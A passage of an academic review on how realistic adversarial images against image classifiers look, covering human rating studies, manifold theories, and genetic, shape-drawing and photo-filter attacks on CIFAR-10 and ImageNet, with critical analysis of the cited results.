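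Distribution-based measures treat realism as a property of a whole set of images, but people judge one image at a time. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) describes this as a conceptual limitation of these measures.

### Scoring one image without the original

A generative model can estimate how probable an image is, but a high probability doesn't make the image realistic. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. Ten heads in a row has a probability of about 0.12%, while any particular sequence of five heads and five tails has a probability of about 0.10%. All heads is therefore the most probable sequence, but a long run of only heads would make people suspect a fault.

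Theis proposes

$$U(x) = -\log P(x) - K(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of the image among real ones and $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A high $U$ means that the image is unrealistic. For a thousand heads, the first term is about 971 bits, but a very short program can print them, so $U$ is large. No program can compute $K$ in general, so practical measures can only approximate the formula.

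Theis also warns that a measure may work on existing images but fail once a search optimizes it, because the search can produce images with flaws that the measure misses. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that changes people can't see often change which of two images LPIPS and similar measures rate as closer to a third. So if a genetic algorithm uses LPIPS as an objective, a low LPIPS in its final images is weak evidence of realism, and the researchers should test those images another way.

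A detector is a program meant to distinguish altered or generated images from real ones. AEROBLADE checks whether an image came from a common type of generator by compressing and reconstructing it and measuring the error with LPIPS. Such a detector may flag an image that looks perfect to people, so its result doesn't measure how real the image looks to them. The result matters mainly when the defender uses a detector.

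Fazlija and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate images on the same scale as their human participants. It rated 96% of the real photographs positively. It rated 89–95% of the images from four attacks negatively, but only 61% and 29% of those from the other two. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $5, compared with $293 for a human study, so GPT-4o is useful for a first check.

### Asking people

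Human studies measure realism directly, but their results depend on the task. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared clean and attacked images side by side. They picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs for a new patch attack and in 94.5% for an older one. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images one at a time. They flagged 42% of the altered images at an l-infinity limit of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often participants flagged clean images by mistake. Participants were also less accurate on the clean images at the lower limit.

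In a second test in the same paper, attacks with the same l-infinity limit of 16/255 differed greatly in visibility. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% from each of the two least visible attacks.

The SCOOTER study is much larger. Each of 346 people rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). All six attacks targeted the same adversarially trained classifier. Three change colours, and the other three (DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP) use diffusion models, a type of image generator. The last column gives a version of FID that uses a different network's features.

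| Attack | Success rate | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Gap | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 696 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 793 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 548 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 1,329 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 1,865 |

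An attack would count as imperceptible if the data showed that the gap was no more than 0.2, and none of the six attacks came close to meeting this standard. It is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen with any attack if the study is small.

Fazlija's group conclude that success against the classifier doesn't correlate with imperceptibility. But among the six attacks in their table, the more successful ones tend to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off or rule one out.

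The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks almost in reverse, with NCF, the most conspicuous, as the best. Set size may explain much of this, because the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets. Only successful images count, so NCF's set has over 2,700 images and AdvPP's has 241. The result is still a good reason not to compare Fréchet distances between attacks with different success rates.

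### Reporting success and realism together

The simplest combined measure is the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and pass a stated human test. In the CIFAR-10 labelling study, the classifier got 26.3% of the attacked images wrong. Counting the 727 invalid images as failed attacks lowers this share to 19.0%. The paper also removes them from the total, which gives 20.5%.

A curve shows more, because it doesn't commit the reader to one standard of realism. Here are two made-up attacks on 100 photographs each:

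| Share of viewers who notice the change | Successes, attack P | Successes, attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 20 | 45 |
| At most 25% | 50 | 60 |
| At most 50% | 80 | 65 |
| Any | 99 | 70 |

A paper that reported only the last row would make P look much better, but Q is the better choice for an attacker who has to get past a person. Laidlaw and colleagues plot success against perceptibility in this way. They tested each attack on a classifier trained against it, so the curves partly reflect how well each kind of training worked.

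Another option is to reduce a curve to the area under it. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, do this with the adversarial hypervolume, which measures a classifier's robustness over a range of perturbation sizes. They run a white-box attack at ten evenly spaced limits and record the lowest margin it achieves at each. The margin is the correct class's probability minus the highest other probability, and it counts as zero once the classifier is wrong. These points approximate the Pareto front between margin and size. Each margin is multiplied by the width of its interval, and the products are added up. With five limits instead of ten, two made-up classifiers might give:

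| Limit, as a share of the maximum | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, first classifier | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 × 1.50 = 0.30 |
| Margin, second classifier | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 1.05 = 0.21 |

The first classifier has the larger hypervolume, although the attack fools it at 0.8 and never fools the second. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues likewise found that removing synthetic images from their training data lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 54.7% to 40.8% but raised the hypervolume from 0.46 to 0.56. They suggest that the classifier had become overconfident, which raises the margins on the images it still gets right.

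The hypervolume uses a norm for the size of the change, so it does not directly measure realism. The same calculation would work if that axis showed LPIPS or the share of viewers who notice the change, and if the attack's success rate replaced the margin. For attack P above, most of the area would then come from changes that many viewers notice, so the curve should appear alongside the total.

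## Why can a search without a generative prior produce unrealistic images?

A genetic search over pixels can produce unrealistic images because nothing in it favors natural-looking ones, apart from the photograph it starts with. A generative prior, which is a learned model of natural images, addresses this by restricting or guiding what the search can produce.

A restrictive prior replaces the pixels with a shorter list of numbers, called a latent vector, which a generative model turns into an image. The generator that Nesmachnow and Toutouh used for CIFAR-10 computes all 3,072 pixel values from 80 numbers and a class label, so it can't produce most combinations of pixel values. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a looser restriction, in which the attacker adds the difference between two generated images to the original photograph.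 A guiding prior lets the search change any pixel but includes the model's estimate of the image's probability in the fitness. Early attacks of this kind used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes diffusion models as powerful newer priors.

### Natural images are a tiny part of pixel space

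Each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has 256 possible levels, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. Almost all of them look like coloured television static. PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each value from the ones before it, gives a rough idea of how few look like photographs. It needs an average of 3.02 bits per value for the CIFAR-10 test images, according to *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). A value that could equally well be anything needs 8. If all natural images were equally probable, their share of pixel space would be about

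$$2^{3072 \times (3.02 - 8)} \approx 10^{-4605}$$

A better model would need fewer bits, so the true share is probably even smaller.

Natural images also vary in relatively few ways. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the set of images in a CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions, which means that only about 20 independent kinds of small change turn one natural image into another. Their method tends to underestimate the number of dimensions, but *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) also found far fewer than the number of pixels in CIFAR-10 and six other datasets.

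### What mutation and crossover do to neighboring pixels

In a photograph, neighboring pixels usually have similar colours. Mutation changes each value without regard to its neighbors. The table shows one colour in a made-up 4-by-4 patch of sky, before and after a mutation that moves every value by up to 0.05, as GenAttack's starting noise does:

| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.63, 0.68 |
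| 2 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.65, 0.57, 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.61, 0.62, 0.63, 0.64 | 0.66, 0.61, 0.65, 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.61, 0.62, 0.63, 0.64 | 0.57, 0.64, 0.67, 0.59 |

The average difference between side-by-side pixels rises from 0.01 to almost 0.06, and the smooth gradient turns into grain. Brightening or darkening the whole patch would have looked natural, but there was only a 1 in 32,768 chance that all 16 changes would have the same sign.

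As in the SSIM example of sky and fur, noise does more damage where the picture is smooth. If neighboring pixels have a correlation of $\rho$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$ reduces the correlation to

$$\rho' = \rho \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

Uniform noise between −0.05 and +0.05 has a standard deviation of about 0.029. In a smooth patch with $\sigma = 0.02$, this noise would reduce a correlation of 0.9 to 0.29. Across a whole photograph with $\sigma = 0.25$, the same correlation would fall only to 0.89.

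Crossover does little extra harm while every candidate is the same photograph with different faint noise, because mixing noise just gives more noise. It does more harm when the parents differ visibly. For example, if one parent has a green leaf and the other a brown one, a child that takes each value at random from either parent gets a speckled leaf. Some speckles have colours that neither parent had, because a pixel's red, green and blue values can come from different parents. Swapping whole blocks would avoid the speckles but could leave seams.

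### Why selection doesn't repair the damage

Selection would remove these images if they scored badly, but a classifier's score measures which class fits best, not whether the image looks natural. Even a perfect classifier would have this problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ for an image $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}$$

PixelCNN gives a typical test photograph a probability of around $10^{-2793}$. Suppose a patch of static has a probability of $10^{-5000}$ among frog pictures and $10^{-5004}$ among pictures of each of the other nine classes. If the classes are equally common, a classifier should give "frog" a probability of 99.9%, even though the static would be an extremely unlikely picture of a frog. The classifier has no "none of these" option, so its ten probabilities must add up to 1.

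A norm limit doesn't select for natural images either. At 8/255, each value can take 17 levels, so about $10^{3780}$ images lie within the limit around a typical photograph, and nearly all of them are that photograph with added noise.

### Evolving images from scratch

In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that people could not recognize but that classifiers labelled with near certainty. The images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because most had no original photograph and no correct label to preserve. Nguyen and colleagues attacked one network trained on MNIST digits and another trained on ImageNet photographs, but none trained on CIFAR-10.

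Their algorithm kept the best image so far for each class. In each step it mutated one of these images and checked whether the result beat the current best for any class. They compared two encodings, or ways of storing an image for the search to alter:

- **The direct encoding** stores every pixel value separately. The values start as random noise and mutate independently, at a rate that begins at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations.
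- **The indirect encoding** stores a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Mutating the network changes many pixels together. A sine function in it can produce stripes, for example, and a bell-shaped function can make the left and right sides symmetrical.

| Dataset | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
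| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The direct encoding produced static. It did badly on ImageNet, where it had to search 196,608 values, though it still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The indirect encoding removed the static by making neighboring pixels vary together. Its images had clean shapes and repeated patterns, often with a feature of the class, but the objects weren't recognizable. The "baseball", for instance, had red stitching on a white background but didn't look like a ball.

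The indirect encoding could produce recognizable objects. On the website PicBreeder, people who chose the parents themselves had used the same kind of encoding to evolve pictures that both people and the ImageNet network could recognize. This suggests the classifier's score was a large part of the problem. The ImageNet search had 1,000 objectives, one for each class, but none measured realism. Adding objectives doesn't make images realistic unless at least one of them depends on how realistic the image looks.

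Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a class for fooling images and retraining the networks. On MNIST, even after 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still produced images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained ImageNet network put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures in the new class, so it had apparently learned to detect the encoding's style.

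"Unrecognizable" is a bit too strong, because people can evidently pick up hints of the class in some of these images, though they rarely see the object. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the indirectly encoded images with two possible labels each, and they picked the network's label 74% of the time. But the other label was random, so people could often choose by colour or shape alone, since a yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that agreement was only about 10% when people chose among all 48 labels, where guessing would give 2%. In their own test with four labels that all suited the image's colours or shapes, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For directly encoded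 MNIST images, agreement was no better than chance.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the same weakness on CIFAR-10, using gradients instead of a genetic algorithm. They started with random static and altered it until the classifier gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. For an ordinary classifier with 94.8% accuracy, the results still looked like static. They measured how varied these images were with the participation ratio,

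$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction. It was about 3,060 for these images and about 10 for natural images of a class.

The 3,060 is partly due to the starting images, since pure static would score close to 3,072. But the result still shows that the classifier will classify a huge variety of static as any class the attacker chooses. Adversarially trained classifiers were less permissive. For one that withstands attacks on 71% of test images at 8/255, the same procedure produced a recognizable deer, dog and horse, though most of the images for the other classes still looked like noise. The score of such a classifier therefore contains some information about what an object looks like.

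### On and off the set of natural images

Researchers often picture natural images as a thin, curved sheet in pixel space, called a manifold. Images on the sheet look natural, and moving one slightly off it adds something that photographs don't contain. Under the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie off the sheet, where the classifier has had no training examples.

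Random noise leaves the sheet almost at a right angle. If the sheet has 20 dimensions, the expected share of the noise's squared length that lies along it is

$$\frac{20}{3072} \approx 0.7\%$$

A genetic attack that starts with random noise therefore starts off the manifold, before any selection takes place.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that gradient attacks leave the data manifold in much the same way. They made a dataset of letters by rotating, stretching and shifting characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images belonged to the manifold. The closest point on the manifold to each adversarial example was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation had moved the image perpendicular to the manifold. A less exact test on handwritten characters gave the same result.

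They also found adversarial examples on the manifold, though with more difficulty. These changed the image in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of an 8. But moving along the manifold can change an image's true class, so they counted an image only if its original class was still the most probable. They enforced this rule with a separate generator for each class. On photographs of faces, most of their on-manifold examples weren't very realistic because the generators were poor. None of these experiments used CIFAR-10.

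Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They split each perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In one attack that turned a plane into a ship, the part along the manifold painted the grass blue, like the sea. The perpendicular part looked like noise, yet it was responsible for nearly all of the change in label. Attacks restricted to the manifold needed much larger changes. This would explain why a search that minimizes a pixel norm tends to find noise, although the visual evidence is a few selected pictures.

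An image can lie off the data manifold and still look realistic. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used PixelCNN to score CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255. All four attacks lowered the images' probability, even though people could barely see the changes, so a generative model can detect changes that people overlook. Random noise also lowered the probability but reduced the classifier's accuracy far less, so leaving the manifold isn't enough to fool a classifier.

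Misclassified images can still be probable. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* describes an attack that optimizes for both a wrong label and a high PixelCNN score. The attack found misclassified images that were more probable under PixelCNN than the original photographs.

A stronger challenge to the off-manifold hypothesis comes from Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They compared an ordinary gradient attack on CIFAR-10 with one that searched a generative model's latent space:

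| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Adversarially trained | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |

The comparison was uneven because the latent attack could change the pixels without limit, so Xiao and colleagues ran a second test with the same l2 limit for both sides. Attacks reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 12% along the 500 directions in which a class's training images vary most, to 22% along the 500 in which they vary least, and to about 5% when any direction was allowed. Attacks along natural directions can evidently be more effective than attacks along unnatural ones. But the manifold has only an estimated 20 dimensions, so many of the images from the 500 natural directions had probably left it as well.

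More recent work hasn't settled why classifiers are so vulnerable away from natural images. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made images that differed greatly from the originals but received the same label from the classifier. They concluded that such images are spread widely through pixel space, which fits Salvatore's finding that classifiers accept a vast range of static. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that on one dataset, the average squared change needed for an untargeted attack fell about fifteenfold as image resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

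### Starting from a photograph

Most genetic attacks on CIFAR-10 begin with a photograph, which makes their images much more realistic than Nguyen's. The photograph partly substitutes for a prior because it supplies the object, the background and the lighting, and a small norm limit stops the search from removing them.

The table applies the correlation formula to uniform noise at several l-infinity limits. It shows how much of the variation between pixels still comes from the photograph, ignoring clipping at black and white:

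| Limit | Whole photograph ($\sigma = 0.25$) | Smooth patch ($\sigma = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 99.5% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 98.7% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.5% |

At the two tighter limits, a frog should still be easy to recognize, but the sky behind it may look grainy. Song's images suggest that the grain could be hard to see at normal size. Attacks that change only a few pixels leave stray dots instead. Both kinds of attack usually make images unrealistic by adding visible noise rather than obscuring the content. The exceptions occur mainly with loose limits and adversarially trained classifiers.

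Nesmachnow and Toutouh say that the lack of a generative model limited the realism of Wu and colleagues' images. This is plausible, but they report no measurement of those images. If Wu and colleagues started their search from photographs and kept the changes small, the images may have had faint grain at worst. The lack of a generative model would still have limited the images' variety, because a search that stays close to a photograph can only produce versions of it.

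## Can realism be improved without a generative model?

Realism can be improved to some extent without a generative model. An attacker can add a measure of appearance to the fitness function, or allow only certain kinds of change, such as the colour filters in a photo app. On CIFAR-10, filter attacks changed the classifier's label on 56% to 80% of the test images without adding pixel noise. How realistic the results look is much less certain, because most of the papers rely on SSIM, a norm or the researchers' own eyes.

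### Scoring appearance

*The Generation of Visually Credible Adversarial Examples with Genetic Algorithms* (2023) has the most relevant human evidence, because it surveyed people about a genetic attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It compared many combinations of fitness function, selection operator and mutation operator to find those whose images looked most like the originals. Survey participants found the resulting images more similar to the originals than images from existing attacks, though the existing attacks were faster. The survey also showed which norms agree best with people's judgments, so a later attacker could use one of them in the fitness function without running another survey. The results are about similarity to the original, which isn't the same as looking like an unaltered photograph.

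*Evolutionary algorithms deceive humans and machines at image classification* (Chitic, Leprévost and Bernard) uses a formula instead of a survey. Its targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.56% accuracy starts from 160 copies of a photograph. In each generation, the ten fittest candidates carry over unchanged, and mutated copies of better candidates replace the 80 least fit. Half of the remaining 70 also mutate. A mutation changes either the colour of a few pixels by one step out of 255 or the intensity of a random circle. Crossover swaps a rectangle between two candidates, which keeps most neighbouring pixels together.

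The fitness, which the search maximizes, has one part for the classifier and one for people:

$$F(x) = A\,p_t(x) - B\,d(x)$$

Here $p_t$ is the target class's probability and $d$ is the sum of the squared changes to the image. A second version of the attack adds $B$ times the SSIM instead of subtracting $B$ times $d$.

As printed, though, the term for human perception can't influence the search. The paper sets $B$ to $10^{-\log_{10} d(x)}$, which equals $1/d(x)$, so $B\,d(x)$ is 1 for every altered candidate. Two candidates with the same target probability tie even if their summed squared changes are 20,000 and 80,000, because each loses 1 point. In the SSIM version, every candidate gains 1 point.

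The program may have used a different rule, such as one weight for a whole generation, but the results are what the printed rule would produce. Chitic and colleagues found neither version clearly better by eye, and the two versions changed pixel values by very similar amounts. If the program followed the printed rule, the images stayed close to the originals only because the search started from exact copies, made small mutations and stopped once the target probability reached 0.95.

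The attack reached that probability in all 90 runs, one for each pairing of ten photographs with their nine possible target classes. The runs took about 42 generations on average, or roughly 6,700 candidate images. GenAttack needed a median of 804 queries, but it stopped as soon as the target class became the most probable. Most pixels changed by fewer than 10 colour steps. Chitic and colleagues expect people to still see the original class, which is plausible for changes this small, but they base this on their own inspection of the images. They acknowledge that the altered images are usually noisier than the originals.

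Appearance has a real effect in their other attack, which tries to leave the classifier undecided, with about 10% on every class. This attack uses fixed weights. In the version with squared changes, it stops only when

$$D + 10^{-8}\, d(x) \le 0.001$$

where $D$ measures how far the ten probabilities are from equal. Since $D$ can't be negative, $d$ can't exceed 100,000. Spread over 3,072 values, that is a typical change of at most

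$$\sqrt{\frac{100{,}000}{3072}} \approx 5.7$$

colour steps, or an l2 norm of about 1.24 on the 0 to 1 scale. The SSIM version gives appearance much less influence, because a fall in SSIM from 1 to 0.8 costs only 0.0002 points. Both versions needed long runs of 142 to 552 generations, or about 23,000 to 88,000 candidate images.

An attacker could also ask a person to judge candidate images during the search. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) does this in a black-box evolutionary attack and reports that around ten questions were enough to find a misclassified image. Nobody could rate all 6,700 candidates from one of the Luxembourg runs, so this approach works only if the search needs very few judgments.

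### Changing only the salient region

Two attacks from 2021 change only the part of the picture that matters most to a classifier. PICA, by Wang and colleagues, uses a second classifier to make a heat map of the regions that support the predicted class. The search may change only pixels where the map is above zero, and only every other one of those, in a checkerboard pattern. NSGA-II then trades off the correct-class probability against the l2 norm.

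*Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* presents LMOA, which uses the same kind of heat map but a different search. As it runs, LMOA trains two small networks to compress the best perturbations found so far, then breeds some of the new ones in compressed form. These networks aren't a generative prior, because they are trained on perturbations rather than photographs.

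Both papers used ImageNet, not CIFAR-10. They compared their attacks with the method of Suzuki and colleagues, which uses MOEA/D to perturb blocks across the whole image. The table shows how many images the classifier still labelled correctly:

| Test | Classifier | No attack | Whole-image attack | Salient region only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICA, 100 images | ResNet-101 | 85% | 7% | 0% |
| PICA, 100 images | Inception-v3 | 83% | 18% | 2% |
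| LMOA, 30 images | ResNet-101 | 100% | 6.7% | 0% |
| LMOA, 30 images | Inception-v3 | 86.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

Limiting the search to the salient region evidently didn't reduce attack success. PICA and LMOA each allowed 10,000 queries per image. In a larger test on 2,000 images, the classifiers again labeled none of the images correctly after LMOA's attack. LMOA's average l2 norm on ResNet-101 was 3.96, compared with 4.82 for ZOO, which used 26 times as many queries. Of the five other attacks tested, three had smaller norms than LMOA on ResNet-101 and four had smaller norms on Inception-v3, but all of them succeeded less often.

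The evidence on realism is more limited. In both papers' example images, the whole-image attack leaves visible noise and the new attack leaves much less. But PICA's tests of the heat map and the checkerboard used one random image each, and LMOA's test of the heat map also used one. Some of LMOA's gain in realism came from multiplying the initial perturbations by 0.2, which made the final changes much harder to see.

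The benefit would probably be smaller on CIFAR-10. A 224-by-224 photograph has 150,528 values, so leaving out most of them makes the search much easier, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072. The object also often fills much of the frame. On an enlarged CIFAR-10 image, a checkerboard of changed and unchanged pixels might even be easy to see.

### Drawing transparent shapes

*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) tests an attack on CIFAR-10 that is restricted to drawing overlapping, partly transparent shapes on the photograph, rather than altering pixels one by one. Each circle takes seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A hundred circles therefore take 700 numbers, less than a quarter of the 3,072 in the image.

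The search keeps one set of shapes. In each step it mutates a copy of the set, draws the shapes and clips the picture so that no value differs from the original by more than 0.05. Clipping reduces even a bright red circle to a faint tint. The search then scores the clipped picture with GenAttack's fitness function and keeps the better of the two sets.

Williams and Li attacked 100 photographs on three classifiers. They tried all nine wrong labels for each photograph, which makes 900 targeted attempts per classifier, with a cap of 10,000 queries per attempt. The ranges below cover the three classifiers:

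| Shapes | Numbers to search | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 35 | 54.4–58.6% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 5 triangles | 50 | 73.0–80.9% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 5 rectangles | 40 | 74.6–82.7% | 944–1,095 |
| 35 triangles | 350 | 90.0–95.8% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89.4–95.8% | 1,199–1,556 |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94.3–99.0% | 893–1,089 |

With 100 circles, the attack succeeded about as often as GenAttack (96.5%) at the same limit, although the classifiers were different. Williams and Li found that even their weakest setting beat GenAttack, so GenAttack must have scored below 60% in their test. But they made GenAttack search a coarse 8-by-8 grid and enlarge the result, and they stopped it after 10,000 queries instead of 100,000. Their result therefore doesn't show that shapes are much better than GenAttack at its original settings.

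The shapes probably change the kind of flaw more than its size. Inside a circle, neighboring pixels mostly shift together, which produces a patch of tint instead of grain. SSIM would be higher for the patch, as it was for the brightened sky compared with the noisy one in the earlier example. But a hundred circles produce many edges. Each radius can be up to 5.3 pixels, so at random starting sizes about three circles would cover each pixel, fewer near the border. Five circles would leave most of the picture unchanged, but attacks with five circles succeed much less often.

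Williams and Li control appearance only through the 0.05 limit, and the successful images use nearly all of it. Their results therefore show that structured changes can keep success high, but not that people find them more realistic than noise. The number of queries needed to change pixels separately is still a concern in newer work. *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (2025), which covers attacks on methods for explaining a classifier's decisions, criticizes earlier attacks in its field for the same reason.

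### Applying photo filters

A filter is a stricter limit, because it treats the whole picture by one rule. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) uses five filters modelled on Instagram's. One of them, Clarendon, brightens light areas and darkens dark ones, while Juno strengthens reds and yellows. Each filter has an intensity, which controls its effect, and a strength $s$, which blends the filtered picture $x^*$ with the original:

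$$(1 - s)\,x + s\,x^*$$

If a value is 0.40 in the original and 0.60 after filtering, a strength of 0.25 gives 0.45.

The attack is universal, so it looks for one combination of filters that fools the classifier on as many photographs as possible. An outer genetic algorithm chooses the sequence of filters. For each sequence, an inner search adjusts each filter's intensity and strength, using a second genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy or a simple tournament between the current settings and a randomly changed version of them. The best results came from using each of the five filters once. The outer search then has only 5! = 120 orders to choose from, and the inner search has ten numbers to adjust.

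NSGA-II ranks the combinations on two objectives, the share of images whose label changes and the share that a detector flags. The detector, Feature Squeezing, reduces an image's colour levels and smooths it, then checks whether the classifier's probabilities shift. Smoothing often removes pixel noise, which shifts the probabilities and exposes the attack. A tint over the whole image mostly survives, so filters are likely to do well against this detector even without an objective that rewards avoiding detection. Every reported result comes from a search that included this objective, so it's unclear how much it helped.

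Later in 2021, Baia, Milani and Poggioni, in *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*, added image quality as a third objective. Both versions chose their filters using 200 CIFAR-10 images and then applied them to the other 9,800 test images. Below, the detection rate is the share of successful images that the detector flagged, and the last column combines the two rates:

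| Quality objective | Filters | Inner search | Success | Detected | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | Tournament | 56.3% | 4.5% | 53.8% |
| No | 5 | Genetic algorithm | 63.8% | 3.4% | 61.6% |
| No | 5 | Evolution strategy | 63.7% | 3.5% | 61.5% |
| Yes | 5 | Evolution strategy | 71.87% | 2.44% | 70.1% |
| Yes | 6 | Evolution strategy | 78.59% | 1.92% | 77.1% |
| Yes | 7 | Evolution strategy | 79.51% | 2.33% | 77.7% |
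| Yes | 8 | Evolution strategy | 79.18% | 1.21% | 78.2% |

The second version's higher success rates are more likely due to its longer search than to the quality objective. It ran for six passes over the 200 images instead of three, and it had more filters available. Adding an objective would normally make success harder.

The first paper acknowledges that other attacks succeed more often, in some cases on over 90% of images, but argues that a fair comparison should exclude images that a defence would catch. It cites a detection rate of 84.5% for Feature Squeezing across eleven older attacks on CIFAR-10. At that rate, even an attack that always fooled the classifier would get only 15.5% of its images through, compared with about 62% for the filters. The argument holds for this detector, but a defender who expected filters would use a different one.

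These success rates are also unusual in counting any change in the classifier's label as a success, even one that corrects a wrong label. However, the attacker can't adapt the filters to each image, which makes the task harder. The search's computation is also spread over many images. The first version's settings imply roughly 100,000 image evaluations, or about ten for each of the 9,800 test images, not counting the detector's extra computation.

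For the quality objective, Baia and colleagues first tried three existing scores that rate an image without its original, but none clearly tracked the filters' effects. They then trained an autoencoder on clean images and used its reconstruction error as the score, because an unusual image should be harder to reconstruct. This is already a borderline case under the definition used for generative priors, since a learned model of natural images guides the search.

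Baia and colleagues describe certain results as "dull and sandblasted" and note that the autoencoder still didn't penalize them enough. One possible reason is that dull pictures have less contrast, which makes them easier to reconstruct accurately. If halving the contrast also halved every reconstruction error, the mean squared error would fall to a quarter of its value, and the search would favour washed-out colours.

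Filters avoid grain and stray dots and leave outlines in place, so people will probably still recognize the object, but the colours may not look natural. In the human study by Fazlija and colleagues, people rated images from NCF and cAdv, two attacks that change colours, as the most obviously modified.

More recent universal attacks haven't all taken this approach. Wang and colleagues still measure visibility with a norm in their 2026 attack, which shrinks a single noise pattern during the search.

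### What an appearance objective costs

The clearest test of the trade-off comes from a later version of the filter attack on a different task. In a doctoral thesis, Baia, in *One-for-Many*, attacked a model that names the activity in a photograph and writes a sentence explaining its answer. An attack succeeded if it changed the activity but left the meaning of the explanation roughly the same. Baia ran the search with and without SSIM as an objective, applying filters either to selected regions or to the whole picture:

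| What the search optimized | Success, selected regions | SSIM | Success, whole picture | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (random filters) | 21.87% | 0.86 | 22.86% | 0.73 |
| SSIM only | 26.93% | 0.95 | 28.16% | 0.84 |
| Explanation only | 51.33% | 0.73 | 63.09% | 0.72 |
| Both | 43.47% | 0.92 | 47.62% | 0.84 |

Adding SSIM to the explanation objective lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points in selected regions and raised SSIM by 0.19. Across the whole picture, success fell by about 15 points and SSIM rose by 0.12. The search that used both objectives in selected regions had the highest SSIM of any that succeeded more than 40% of the time.

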